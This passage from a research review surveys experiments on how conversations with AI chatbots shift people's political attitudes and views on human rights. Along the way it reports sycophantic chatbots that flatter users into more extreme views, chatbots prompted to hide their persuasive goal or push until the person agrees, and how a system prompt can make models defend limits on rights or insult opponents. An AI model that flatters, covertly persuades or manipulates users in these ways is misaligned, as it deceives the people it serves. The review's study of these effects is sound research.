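personal focus = (4 × openness to change + 3 × self-enhancement) ÷ 7 − (conservation + self-transcendence) ÷ 2

Openness to change covers independence and new experiences, self-enhancement covers achievement and power, conservation covers security and tradition, and self-transcendence covers care for other people and the wider world. A negative score means a person gives more weight to conservation and self-transcendence.

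For example, suppose a participant scores 4.5 on openness, 3.5 on self-enhancement, 4.2 on conservation and 5.0 on self-transcendence. Their personal focus would be 4.07 − 4.60 = −0.53. If their self-enhancement rose to 4.5 and nothing else changed, their personal focus would rise to −0.10. They would still care about others as much as before, but ambition would matter more to them relative to that concern.

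Compared with people who read the fixed text, personal focus rose by 0.43 points after a conversation with ChatGPT, 0.38 with Claude and 0.31 with Gemini. The score runs from −5 to 5, so these shifts are about 3% to 4% of its range. They came mainly from higher self-enhancement. Direct ratings of self-transcendence fell by at most 0.20 points, so Rahman and colleagues don't interpret the change as a comparable loss of concern for others. The difference from the control group had almost disappeared by the next dilemma.

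The conversations also took about four minutes longer than reading the text, so the experiment can't separate the effect of talking with an AI from that of spending more time on the dilemma. The subject matter may explain the direction of the shift. All three dilemmas set someone's own plans against the needs or wishes of people close to them, and a helpful conversation partner might spend time on what that person wants. A conversation about asylum or torture could bring different values to mind.

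Still, the experiment suggests how an AI could affect people's views on rights without lowering their agreement with those rights. After a conversation about riots, someone might continue to rate freedom of assembly 10 out of 10 but give security more weight than before when the two conflict. A question that made the person choose between the two could detect this change, but a separate slider for each right would miss it.

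### What models write about rights

The direction of any influence depends partly on what models write about rights. Several teams have tested what models write, but not how it affects readers. In *Hedging and Non-Affirmation*, Javed, Yanni and colleagues (2026) asked seven models 23 questions about each of 205 national and stateless groups. The questions were drawn from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and one asked whether the group should have the right to own property. The team counted an answer as hedging if it raised an opposing view, unless it did so only to refute that view.

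None of the models hedged on slavery or torture. They hedged most often on taking part in elections, and most often failed to give a clear yes on the right to return to one's country. They also gave many such answers on property, protest and displacement. In one example, a model clearly supported a stateless group's right to return, but when asked about the people of a particular country, it included a section of arguments against that right, including national security and illegal immigration.

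Gemini 2.5 Pro hedged at least once for 28.6% of the groups, compared with 10.7% for GPT-4.1 and 2.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Hedging was less common than these percentages suggest, because they count a group if even one of its 23 answers was hedged. If Gemini had hedged exactly once for each affected group, about 1% of its answers would have been hedged. The true share was somewhat higher because some groups received several hedged answers. Every model hedged more often when the researchers added "Given their history" to the questions.

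Javed and colleagues report that hedging depended significantly on the group in four of the seven models. The evidence is very strong for Gemini 2.5 Pro and weaker for the others, partly because the statistical test they used is unreliable for events this rare. They argue that any such difference is a fault, because human rights apply equally to everyone. This is persuasive when a model affirms a right for one group and treats the same right as debatable for another, but less so when the dispute is about how a right applies. For example, whether a government must readmit the grandchildren of people who fled is partly a legal question about who counts as a citizen, and a model that left out the disagreement would give an incomplete answer.

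Other tests directly measure whether AI models endorse limits on rights. For *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026), Samway, Takagi and colleagues wrote 144 scenarios in which a government restricts a right, and translated them into seven other languages. A second AI scored each model's written answer from 1 (strongly rejects the restriction) to 5 (strongly endorses it). With no emergency, most models rejected severe restrictions. They accepted such restrictions somewhat more when the government cited civil unrest, and much more when it cited a natural disaster. All the models also accepted limits on economic, social and cultural rights, such as education, more readily than limits on civil and political rights.

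Accepting some of these limits need not conflict with human rights. The Declaration allows laws to limit rights to protect other people's rights or public order, and closing a road after an earthquake restricts movement for a good reason. The models accepted mild restrictions more readily than severe ones. Samway and colleagues also compared the models with four people on 20 of the scenarios. In written answers, most models accepted restrictions more often than the people did. When the models had to choose a number from 1 to 5, none differed significantly from the people. Four people are too few to show what the public thinks, but the two results show that the form of a question can change how a model appears to treat rights.

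The language of the question also affected the answers. GPT-3.5's average score was 2.8 in Spanish and 4.6 in Hindi, so two people who asked about the same restriction in the two languages could have received opposite answers. System prompts had an even larger effect on some models. When instructed to defend government authority, Gemma 3 27B went from mostly rejecting restrictions to accepting nearly all of them, while Claude Sonnet 4 still mostly rejected them. An organisation could therefore make some models defend limits on rights with a sentence or two in the system prompt.

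A more recent test put 1,124 questions to four chatbots between November 2025 and February 2026. In *UDHRBench* (Raad, Morssy and colleagues, 2026), experts judged whether each answer was in line with the Declaration:

| Chatbot | In line (%) | Partly in line (%) | Not in line (%) | No usable answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.1 | 73.1 | 15.5 | 11.2 | 0.1 |
| Fanar 2 (Qatar) | 50.3 | 27.0 | 10.2 | 12.5 |
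| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.8 | 15.5 | 35.8 | 0 |
| Grok 4.1 | 45.4 | 12.5 | 42.1 | 0 |

The researchers designed half of the questions to bring out hidden conflicts with human rights, so these percentages don't describe ordinary conversations. When the chatbots failed, they usually justified restricting a right by appealing to efficiency, safety or science, and rarely rejected the right itself. Three of them, for example, cited crime statistics to support heavier police patrols in some neighbourhoods, without mentioning that more patrols lead to more arrests, which then seem to justify the patrols.

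Some of these verdicts are disputable. Grok and Gemini supported detaining a person who had made credible public death threats but had not acted on them, and the experts marked both answers as contrary to the ban on arbitrary detention. Many people who support that ban would agree with the chatbots, because they would see a credible death threat as an offence in itself. The experts agreed closely with one another, but two of them had also written the questions, so their agreement doesn't show that other human-rights specialists would judge the answers the same way. The benchmark has the same difficulty as a survey, in that almost everyone accepts the principle but people disagree about what it requires.

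A supportive answer can also contain assumptions that work against the group it supports. Researchers asked LLMs hundreds of questions about transgender issues and found that most answers were favourable but included outdated, transphobic ideas, according to Northeastern University's *When asking LLMs questions on trans issues, the answers may surprise you* (2026). A test that recorded only whether a model supported equal rights would have missed these ideas.

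### Why this could matter if agreement can't rise

People often decide whether to support a particular curfew or a party that wants to close a border, but rarely whether they accept freedom of movement itself. If an AI presents each restriction as a sensible response to an emergency, its users could come to accept more restrictions while still truthfully saying that they believe in the right, so they might not notice the change themselves.

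If a model hedges about the rights of particular groups, it could have an effect that averages hide. Suppose researchers measure support for the right to return for 20 groups, and a model's answers lower support by 5 points for one group and leave the rest unchanged. The average across the 20 groups would fall by only 0.25 points, too small a change for almost any study to detect. The 5-point loss of public support could still matter a great deal to members of that one group, particularly if they already depend on other countries to protect them.

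These answers can also reach people who never use a chatbot. Javed and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which more than half of UK journalists used AI for work at least once a week. If a journalist asks a chatbot for background on a displaced people and it gives a balanced debate about whether they should be allowed home, that framing may end up in a news story.

None of the tests of models shows that this influence occurs. The experiments with default models suggest a shift of perhaps 2 to 4 points out of 100 on political questions. The shift could be smaller on questions of rights, because people may hold those views more firmly than their views on candidates and may reject an answer that plainly conflicts with a principle they care about. Slanted answers may have larger effects on unfamiliar subjects, though, and most people know little about the Sahrawis or the Rohingya, two of the stateless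 groups in the study by Javed and colleagues.

An experiment could test whether an AI changes people's views on a right by asking about that right in three forms. Participants might rate their support for the general right to seek asylum, the same right for a named group, and a proposal to suspend it after a natural disaster. Researchers would then randomly assign them to talk with a model that affirms the right, a model that hedges about it, or a model that discusses something else, and repeat the questions. If the hedging model lowered support only for the named group's right or raised support only for the suspension, a survey that asked only about the general right would miss the change.

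## Which way do people move, and who moves most?

People can respond to an AI in at least four ways. They can move towards its position, towards the centre of the scale, further in the direction they already leaned, or away from the AI (backfire). These patterns overlap, because an AI that argues for one end of the scale can move its opponents towards the centre and its supporters further towards that end. To tell the patterns apart, researchers have to vary the AI's position relative to the person's.

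An average can hide a mixture of them. Suppose that 40 out of 100 people move one point towards the AI, ten move two points away and 50 stay where they are. The average shift is

(40 × 1 − 10 × 2) ÷ 100 = 0.2

The average would also be 0.2 if 20 people moved one point towards the AI's view and nobody moved away. A campaign might not care which happened, but it matters a lot to anyone who worries that AI will divide people.

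### Chatbots that argue for the middle

Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, built a chatbot that argued for a middle position on US aid to Ukraine. In December 2024, 811 Americans chose one of seven statements about this aid, from stopping all support (1) to doing whatever it takes to help Ukraine win (7). Walter excluded people who chose 4, which meant keeping support at its current level. The others could talk with GPT-4o for six minutes. For one group, the system prompt instructed the model to argue for option 4 and supplied arguments against both cutting and increasing aid.

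Walter calls the control group's chatbot neutral, but it was prompted to validate people's opinions and leave them more confident. The table shows how answers changed in the two groups.

| Answer after the conversation | Moderating chatbot (%) | Validating chatbot (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Closer to the centre | 32.8 | 9.1 |
| Unchanged | 62.1 | 83.7 |
| Further from the centre | 4.6 | 6.7 |
| Same distance, opposite side | 0.5 | 0.5 |

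Most people gave the same answer as before. On average, the moderating chatbot brought people 0.39 steps closer to the centre than the validating one did, or about 6.5 points on a 100-point scale. Walter's summary describes this as a drop in polarisation of about 20 percentage points, which makes the movement sound larger than it was.

In the group with the moderating chatbot, liberals' average score fell from 4.70 to 4.53 and conservatives' rose from 2.84 to 2.95. These shifts would mostly cancel out in the overall mean, which would have fallen by only 0.03 if there had been equal numbers of liberals and conservatives.

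This experiment can't distinguish movement towards the centre from movement towards the AI's position, because the AI argued for the centre. It also treats the current level of aid as the moderate policy. If the government had doubled its aid before the study, the same option would have described a much more generous policy.

In August 2025, Walter compared the chatbot with other ways of delivering the same arguments. 838 Americans said how much they agreed that the country should admit fewer immigrants. Some talked with a moderating chatbot, some talked with a participant from the opposing side who could earn a $1 bonus by changing their minds, and some read the arguments as plain text.

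Answers moved significantly closer to the centre after people used the chatbot (p = 0.016) or read the text (p < 0.001), while the change after a conversation with a human could be due to chance (p = 0.14). The three groups did not differ significantly from each other. Walter concludes that the methods work about equally well, but every group received arguments, so the experiment can't show how much any method changed people's answers. Everyone started away from the centre, and some people would probably have moved towards it anyway.

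Participants enjoyed the chatbot more than the text and felt it addressed their concerns better, but it moved them no further than the text did. This fits the evidence that people change their answers largely because of the information they receive. Within the chatbot conversations, people who read more arguments moved less, possibly because stubborn people were given more arguments. In the Ukraine experiment, the prompt told the chatbot not to end the conversation until the person accepted option 4, and the same instruction may have applied here.

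### Arguing against people's most extreme views

In *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence*, Hruschka and Appel (2026) used chatbots that argued for the other side instead of the middle. Their 1,035 American participants rated their views on Ukraine, the budget deficit, guns and energy on 11-point scales. GPT-4o-mini then argued against each person's most extreme view. A blunt version argued firmly and directly, a receptive version hedged and acknowledged the person's points, and a third version did what the receptive one did but also asked questions to show that it was listening. The control group chatted about firefighters.

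Across the two experiments, the blunt chatbot and the one that listened reduced extremity by almost the same amount, 0.28 and 0.27 standard deviations more than the firefighter chat. That is roughly 3 points out of 100, judging by how much people's changes varied. The groups did not differ significantly in the first experiment, which had 508 party supporters, so the evidence for this effect depends on combining the two.

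Comparing answers before and after the chat would have exaggerated the effect. Extremity fell by about 0.6 points on the 11-point scale on average across all participants, including the control group, who had only discussed firefighters. The figures imply that the control group became less extreme by 0.3 to 0.4 points. Hruschka and Appel had picked each person's most extreme answer, which made some drift back towards the centre especially likely.

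The reported depolarisation is also what we would expect from persuasion when an AI argues against people near the ends of a scale. The same chatbot might have moved someone who started at 6 past the centre to the other side of the scale.

### Making an argument or hearing it from the AI

People might move towards the arguments they hear from an AI, but they might also persuade themselves by arguing for a view they reject. Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) compared these two influences in *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*. They recruited 527 Americans, of whom 469 argued with GPT-5.1 about topics such as postal voting and oil drilling. In half of the conditions, people were asked to defend their own view, and in the other half to play devil's advocate. The AI always argued against the side the person was arguing for, so those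 playing devil's advocate heard arguments for their own view.

A supporter of postal voting either defended it and read the AI's case against it, or played devil's advocate and wrote the case against it while the AI defended it. People who defended their own view softened more, both in their stance (by 0.20 standard deviations) and in how much better they rated their own side than their opponents (0.21). The researchers had predicted in their preregistration that playing devil's advocate would do more to reduce hostility between the two sides, as studies of classroom debates had suggested.

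The AI's arguments seem to have influenced participants more than their own did. Zhu and colleagues suggest that devil's advocates were less willing to reconsider because a knowledgeable chatbot was eloquently defending what they really believed. Some of the gap may arise simply because about 17% of the devil's advocates didn't argue against the AI.

This result doesn't contradict the autocomplete experiments, where writing one side's case may have helped to change people's minds. The AI's suggestions in those experiments supported the same side as the user's text, whereas here the AI argued against whatever the user wrote.

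Zhu and colleagues also asked 58 people to write an essay without AI. Among participants who defended their own view, those who talked with the AI shifted 0.43 standard deviations further towards the other side than the essay writers did. The essay groups are too small for a precise estimate, but the difference makes sense because nobody responded to the essay writers. People who talked with the AI softened on the issue they discussed but not on three others.

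### Chatbots that agree

An AI that agrees with someone could move them further in the direction they already lean. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, using three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four models. They report that sycophantic chatbots, which are overly agreeable and validating, made people's attitudes more extreme. They also found that people enjoyed these chatbots because of the validation, according to PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*, and they warn that this preference could create AI "echo chambers".

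Walter's validating chatbot had no such effect, although it was prompted to strengthen people's confidence. After talking with it, 6.7% of people moved away from the centre and 9.1% moved closer. The seven-point scale may explain part of the difference. People who had already chosen 1 or 7 could not record a more extreme view, and the smallest change anyone could record was about 17 points on a 100-point scale, so many small shifts would have been missed.

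Kim and colleagues had 1,983 participants each discuss an issue of their choice with a GPT-4.1 chatbot. They independently varied whether the chatbot presented itself as a Democrat or a Republican and whether it agreed or disagreed with the participant. After up to four exchanges, participants' positions did not differ detectably between conditions. They should have differed if agreement hardened people's views and disagreement softened them. The lack of softening is more informative than the lack of hardening, because many participants had little room to agree more strongly with a summary of their own opinion.

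A small experiment points the other way. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked 83 students whether economic growth helps to protect the environment. A chatbot based on GPT-3.5 then opposed their arguments, supported them or gave both sides. Afterwards, 59% of students with the opposing chatbot had changed their stance, compared with 31% with the balanced one and 33% with the supportive one.

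The difference between the opposing and balanced chatbots was statistically significant. The difference between the opposing and supportive chatbots was not, although the paper's summary table describes it as significant. The researchers counted any switch between agreement, disagreement and no clear stance, so the percentages don't show which way students moved. A third of the students switched even when the chatbot agreed with everything they argued, which suggests that many had no settled opinion.

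In these experiments, when people move, they usually move towards what the AI argues. This looks like moderation when the AI argues for the centre or against an extreme view, and like entrenchment when it supports the extreme view. Kim and colleagues' results show that a short conversation may not shift people's own views in either direction.

### How common is backfire?

Velez and Liu (2024), in *Confronting Core Issues*, describe how researchers reported in 2010 that correcting a false belief could backfire and strengthen it. Later teams mostly failed to find this effect, including one that tested 52 issues with more than 10,000 people. Defenders of the idea could still argue that these issues weren't personal enough, and that corrections backfire only when they attack a deeply held belief.

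Velez and Liu tested whether arguments about the issues people care about most harden their views. They asked people which issues mattered most to them and had GPT-3 write arguments about their positions. They ran five experiments and designed new questions that left more room for strong attitudes to become stronger. Short, fairly neutral arguments for and against a position did not harden people's views, and neither did longer arguments against it. Some of these calmer texts made people less extreme or less certain. Views became more extreme only when the model wrote harsh, emotional attacks, and they did so in both experiments that used such attacks.

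Bluntness alone doesn't seem to be enough, since Hruschka and Appel's blunt chatbot softened views as much as the one that listened. People only read the insulting messages, so the results don't show how they would respond to an abusive chatbot they could answer or close.

When a control group is available, counting individuals leads to much the same conclusion. Slightly fewer people moved away from the centre with Walter's moderating chatbot than with the validating one. The backfire reported in the defence-spending experiment also mostly disappeared when compared with the results for its neutral chatbot.

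A few people may still have moved away from a chatbot's view in reaction to it. Of those who talked with Walter's moderating chatbot, 4.6% moved away from the centre. Some or even all of them could have done so in reaction to the chatbot, if it also stopped others from drifting outwards by chance. Researchers can compare how much each group moved, but they can't know what a particular person would have answered after a different conversation. They also miss anyone who became so annoyed that they quit before the final question.

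Backfire therefore appears to be uncommon when the AI is civil, as large companies' chatbots usually are. Someone who wanted to make opponents more extreme could probably do so more effectively with a system prompt that told the model to insult them.

### Less extreme views and warmer feelings

Someone can soften their view on gun laws and still dislike the people who disagree with them. Hruschka and Appel's experiments show this most clearly, because their blunt and listening chatbots changed opinions equally but affected feelings differently. After talking to the listening chatbot, people rated those who disagreed with them 0.23 standard deviations more warmly than the control group, who chatted about firefighters, and 0.55 more warmly than people who talked to the blunt one. These figures imply that the blunt chatbot made feelings about 0.3 standard deviations colder than the control chat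 did. On a second measure, which covered traits such as opponents' selfishness and intelligence, the blunt chatbot did no worse than the control.

The receptive chatbot that acknowledged people's points but asked no questions did not produce significantly warmer feelings than the control. Questions may matter because they give people a chance to explain themselves, but only the first experiment included the version without questions, so the evidence is limited.

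People's feelings can also change while their own positions stay the same, as Kim and colleagues found. They measured how much warmer participants felt towards their own party than towards the other party. Compared with a chatbot that shared both the participant's party and opinion, a chatbot from the other party that agreed with the participant reduced this gap by 5.3 points on a 0-to-100 scale, mostly by making people warmer towards the other party.

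A chatbot from the participant's own party that disagreed with them reduced the gap by 3.1 points, but mainly by making people cooler towards their own side. Both results count as reduced affective polarisation on the researchers' measure, but someone who likes their own party less and dislikes the other as much as before has not become more tolerant. Both chatbots also made the parties' positions on the issue seem closer together, by 9.6 and 4.6 points. Most of the effects had disappeared a month later.

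Feelings toward the other side changed less on other measures. Walter's moderating chatbot helped people understand those who disagreed with them about Ukraine, but did not make them like those people more. In the immigration experiment, people sharing a $1 bonus with someone from the opposing side gave away 20 to 25 cents on average, whether they had talked with an AI, talked with a human or read the text.

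An AI can also improve a conversation between two people without taking part in the argument. *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) paired 1,574 people who disagreed about gun regulation. In some pairs, GPT-3 offered one person politer versions of their messages, or versions that acknowledged or restated what the other person had written. Users accepted two thirds of the suggestions. Their partners rated the conversation about 4 percentage points better than people in unassisted chats did, and were about 2.5 points more willing to respect opponents in general. The increase in willingness to respect opponents was about 6 points in conversations long enough for all four planned suggestions.

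People who used the assistant did not change their views on gun laws any more than people who talked without it. Argyle, Bail and colleagues had expected this and consider it an advantage, because the tool did not push people towards a policy. The finding also fits the other results, since the assistant's suggestions changed the tone of messages but not their arguments.

Feelings and opinions are partly linked. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, changes in stance could account for about 15% of the extra reduction in hostility among people who defended their own view. Most of the reduction would then have other causes, such as a more accurate idea of what opponents think. An AI company that wanted its chatbot to reduce hostility would therefore have reason to work on how the chatbot disagrees. A study that measured only policy views would miss most of the result.

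### Who moves most?

People who start far from the AI's position usually move furthest, as they did in the British persuasion trials. This may have nothing to do with personality. Suppose that an AI moves everyone by the same share, s, of their distance from its position:

shift = s × (AI's position − starting answer)

If the AI argues for 10 and s is 0.2, a person at 2 moves 1.6 points and a person at 8 moves only 0.4, although both are equally responsive.

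The feminism experiment by Frantzi and colleagues roughly fits this pattern. The estimates imply that when GPT-4o argued for the position at 0 on the scale, someone who started at 8 moved 21% of the way there, someone who started at 5 moved 19%, and someone who started at 2 moved only about 10%. Opponents moved the most points mainly because they had further to go.

People with strong views can shift too. Hruschka and Appel chose each person's most extreme opinion and found some softening, and Velez and Liu found softening in some tests on the issues that mattered most to people. In Walter's Ukraine experiment, people who strongly supported aid were more likely than others to moderate their views. Large moves of three steps towards the centre were about equally common at both ends of the scale.

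Differences between the parties are less consistent. Walter reports that liberals and conservatives were equally persuadable on Ukraine, but that analysis compares how much the two groups changed across both chatbots, the same weakness as in Fisher and colleagues' analysis of AI knowledge. This weakness also undermines Walter's findings that older people moderated slightly less and more educated people slightly more. Compared with the validating chatbot, the moderating one lowered the average liberal's answer by 0.23 steps and raised the average conservative's by 0.09. Liberals may have been easier to move on this issue, or the difference may be due to chance.

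Kim and colleagues found that Democrats' feelings changed in response to both an agreeing Republican chatbot and a disagreeing Democratic one. Among Republicans, only an agreeing Democratic chatbot had a significant effect. This doesn't establish that the parties differ, because the estimates for the two parties may be close even if only one is significant.

Some party differences may arise because one party misunderstands the other more. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, people talked about environmental policy with a chatbot that represented the other party. Democrats then warmed to the other party by 0.46 standard deviations and Republicans by 0.29. Democrats had greatly underestimated how much Republicans cared about the issue, so Democrats had more to learn. The pattern might reverse on an issue where Republicans have the larger misconception.

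There is only weak evidence that people who trust AI more are more influenced by it. In a planned test, Hruschka and Appel found no sign that people with a better opinion of AI softened more. In Song and colleagues' study, students assigned to an opposing chatbot trusted it less than other students trusted theirs, but changed their stance more often. In Walter's immigration experiment, people who trusted their source moved further, but they rated their trust afterwards, so finding the argument convincing could have raised it. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) found that Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think ChatGPT was biased against their party, so trust may also depend on whether the AI seems to share a person's politics.

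Tests that researchers planned in advance deserve more weight than differences they noticed afterwards.

| Possible influence | Study | Planned in advance? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion of AI | Hruschka and Appel | Yes | No difference found |
| Willingness to admit that one might be wrong | Hruschka and Appel | Yes | No difference found |
| Starting opinion on Ukraine | Walter | Yes | Strong supporters of aid moderated more often |
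| Party | Kim and colleagues | No | Democrats responded to two kinds of chatbot, Republicans to one |
| Topic of conversation | Kim and colleagues | No | Disagreement from one's own party mattered only on topics other than the economy |

The null results in the table, like those of Aldahoul and colleagues, are weaker evidence than they look, because differences between groups are much harder to detect than an overall effect. If researchers split a sample into two equal halves and compare the effects, the typical chance error in the difference is twice the error in the overall effect. They would therefore need four times as many people to detect a difference as large as the overall effect, and 16 times as many to detect one half that size. An experiment that needs 191 people per group to detect an overall effect would need about 3,060 per group to detect a difference between Democrats and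 Republicans half as large as that effect. Hruschka and Appel tested whether people's opinions of AI changed the effect with 527 people in three groups, so they had little chance of detecting a moderate difference between people who trust AI more and those who trust it less.

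## Does it matter whether people know the AI's values?

Participants already have some level of trust in AI before an experiment, but researchers can randomly assign whether to tell them that the chatbot is an AI, that it may be biased, which values it holds, or who made it. Learning that a chatbot is an AI usually changes little. People become noticeably harder to persuade when they learn that it leans towards the party they oppose or that it is trying to persuade them. There is less evidence on the effects of telling people about the AI's values or maker.

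### AI labels

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure users know they are dealing with an AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested such a label in the week before the rule took effect. Their campaign chatbot moved people by 12.6 points out of 100 without a label and by 13.1 points when a card and a banner identified its text as AI-generated. After statistical adjustment, the two groups were almost identical, and the researchers could rule out a difference of more than 3.7 points.

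The label probably failed because people already knew they were talking with an AI. At least 98% of participants in every group said afterwards that they had talked with an AI chatbot, and almost 30% of those who saw no label wrongly remembered seeing one.

*Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about one of four little-debated policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants saw a label saying an expert AI model had written it, some saw a label saying a human policy expert had, and some saw no label. Of those without a label, 39% thought the author was human and 31% thought it was an AI, so the labels gave participants information they often lacked. The messages shifted people's views by 9.7 points on average, and the labels made no significant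 difference. Both labels included the word "expert", though, and a plainer AI label might have made people more sceptical.

Experiments on conspiracy theories give mixed results. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) had a chatbot argue against false or poorly supported beliefs held by 955 people. The beliefs weakened about equally whether the researchers called the chatbot an AI or an expert. But in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) found that confidence in COVID-19 conspiracy theories fell by 7 points when people knew they were talking with an AI and by about 13 when they thought their partner was human.

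Ballot and colleagues left out 87 people who doubted that their partner was human. Judging by the sample sizes, that was nearly a third of the human-label group. If these people were hard to convince in general, leaving them out made the human label look more effective than it was. In the extreme case, where they changed no more than the control group, the human label's advantage would shrink from 5.9 points to about 1.4.

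### Warnings about bias

Between December 2025 and January 2026, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, tested warnings on 2,144 Americans. All of them held at least one economic view that most economists reject, such as the belief that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. GPT-4.1 tried to persuade them of the economists' view in three exchanges, with instructions to stay truthful. Before the conversation, each person saw one of four screens:

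- a blank waiting screen;
- a general notice that AI systems may be biased despite their designers' efforts;
- a warning that ChatGPT had learned from material that leaned towards the party the person opposed;
- a similar warning with details of the political donations and statements of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and a photo of him with a leading politician from that party.

Agreement with the mistaken view fell by 1.20 points on a 0-to-4 scale (30 points out of 100) among people who saw the blank screen, by 0.93 among those who saw the party warning, and by 0.86 among those who saw the version about Altman. The two warnings therefore cut the change by 23% and 28%. The general notice had no detectable effect. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, an earlier version of the paper, reports a difference of only 0.03 points between the general notice and the blank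 screen. People seem to have responded to a warning about AI bias only when the bias was against their own side.

The true reductions may be larger. Because the researchers selected people who held a mistaken view, some answers would probably have drifted away from it without any conversation, and a warning about the AI would not stop that drift. If drift accounted for 0.2 of the 1.20 points, the strongest warning would have cut the AI's effect from 1.00 to 0.66 points, or by 34%.

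In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested a general warning about persuasion, rather than party bias, on 3,208 Americans in two experiments. The warning explained that people can prompt LLMs to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may present only one side of an issue. In the first experiment, GPT-4.1 argued about housing policy, and the warning reduced the change in people's answers by 1.8 points on a 100-point scale.

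In the second experiment, Grok 4.5 argued about one of 15 topics, including background checks for gun buyers, illegal immigration and the death penalty. The general warning reduced attitude change by 3.2 points, just short of statistical significance (p = 0.053). A longer version, which also revealed which side the AI was instructed to argue for, reduced it by 3.5 points. Revealing the AI's side therefore had no detectable additional effect, although the results are consistent with a real difference of up to about three points in either direction.

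Combining both experiments and both versions, Orchinik and Rand estimate that the warnings reduced change by 2.1 points, or 48%. However, people without a warning moved by an average of 8.4 points, and 2.1 is only a quarter of that. The two percentages differ because averaging percentages weights the topics differently from averaging points. "About half" is therefore a rough estimate, and the reduction on a given topic could be closer to a quarter.

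Rauchfleisch and Jungherr disclosed the most, showing one group the chatbot's actual instructions, including its position, its method and the order to hide its goal. This group moved by only 6.3 points. Disclosure reduced the shift by about the same amount for people who had initially supported the policy and people who had opposed it.

| What people learned | Study | Reduction in attitude change, in points out of 100 | Reduction (%) |
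|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot is an AI | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | None detected | None detected |
| AI systems may be biased | DiGiuseppe and Robison | None detected | None detected |
| The AI leans towards the other party | DiGiuseppe and Robison | 6.7 | 23 |
| The same, with details about Altman | DiGiuseppe and Robison | 8.5 | 28 |
| People can prompt an AI to persuade | Orchinik and Rand | 2.1 (both versions) | 48 (both versions) |
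| The chatbot's position, method and hidden goal | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | 6.8 | About 50 |

People who received the stronger warnings stayed engaged in the conversation. DiGiuseppe and Robison found that people who saw the version about Altman wrote and argued more. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants also reported more counterarguing when they knew the chatbot's instructions, and their awareness that someone had tried to persuade them was 0.7 points higher on a seven-point scale. This measures awareness directly, unlike the likeability ratings in the Hong Kong study of moral judgements.

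*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports that in its autocomplete experiments, warning people about the assistant's bias before or after they used it did not reduce the shift in their attitudes. Having a chance to argue may matter here. A writer can ignore a suggested phrase but can't easily argue with it, and once they accept it, it becomes part of their own text. General knowledge about AI may not protect people either, since the evidence that it does, from Fisher and colleagues, is only a correlation.

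### What remains after a warning

At least half of the change usually remained when people were warned. The clearest case is Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, where 6.3 points remained. Their chatbot argued for an assigned position whatever the person thought, so drift towards the middle of the scale should mostly have cancelled out. Even when people could see its instructions, the chatbot moved them further than the default models in earlier trials, which shifted views by 1.5 to 3.7 points. However, the researchers had chosen issues on which people were relatively easy to persuade.

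Warnings may leave so much influence because people still read the AI's facts and arguments. In the simple model of attitudes as an average of considerations, a warning could reduce the weight, w, that a person gives to what the AI adds:

new answer = (n × A + w × m × B) ÷ (n + w × m)

In the invented abortion example, a person with n = 20 considerations averaging A = 8 read m = 5 from the AI averaging B = 2, and their answer moved by 1.2 points, from 8 to 6.8. If a warning halved the weight of the AI's considerations, the new answer would be (160 + 5) ÷ 22.5 = 7.3, a shift of only 0.7 points.

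For the person with a single consideration about covenant marriage, the same warning would give (8 + 5) ÷ 3.5 = 3.7. The shift would shrink only from 5 to 4.3, because this person has little else to go on. Warnings might therefore protect people least on unfamiliar topics, where AI may have the most influence. DiGiuseppe and Robison found no sign that the effect of their warnings depended on how much people said they knew about the topic, but such differences are hard to detect.

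### Stated values

Another approach is to show people the AI's values and let them draw their own conclusions. In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o 15 questions from the World Values Survey and displayed its answers as a chart. One question was about the importance of family, work and religion. The 149 participants in India and the United States then wrote short texts with autocomplete suggestions from the same model.

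In the group that did not see the chart, the AI wrote 36% of the final text. Its share averaged about a fifth lower across the three groups that saw the chart, but only one of them, at 24%, differed significantly from the group that did not. Showing people their own values next to the AI's did not reduce the AI's share further.

Even the significant result is uncertain. The people in that group answered the values questions after writing, whereas the group without a chart answered them before. Thinking about their own values first could have affected how people wrote, so the chart may not explain the whole difference. It is fairer to compare the group without a chart with the people who also answered the questions first but then saw the AI's values, and those people did not rely on the AI significantly less. The statistical test also appears to have treated each person's two texts as if different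 people had written them, which makes the difference look less likely to be due to chance than it was.

Participants wrote about subjects such as a favourite food or a request for leave from work, and most of the AI's suggestions were unrelated to the values on the chart. The participants may have reacted to the idea that an AI has values rather than to any slant in its text. The researchers did not measure attitudes, and people who use less of an AI's text aren't necessarily less influenced by it. In the autocomplete experiments, attitudes shifted even among people who had not accepted the suggestions.

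People's trust in an AI depends partly on its politics. *When AI is (not) in your camp* describes five studies with 3,293 people in the United States and Germany. Both conservatives and liberals placed more trust in chatbots that shared their politics. Making a chatbot seem more similar to participants increased their trust in it and their intention to use it.

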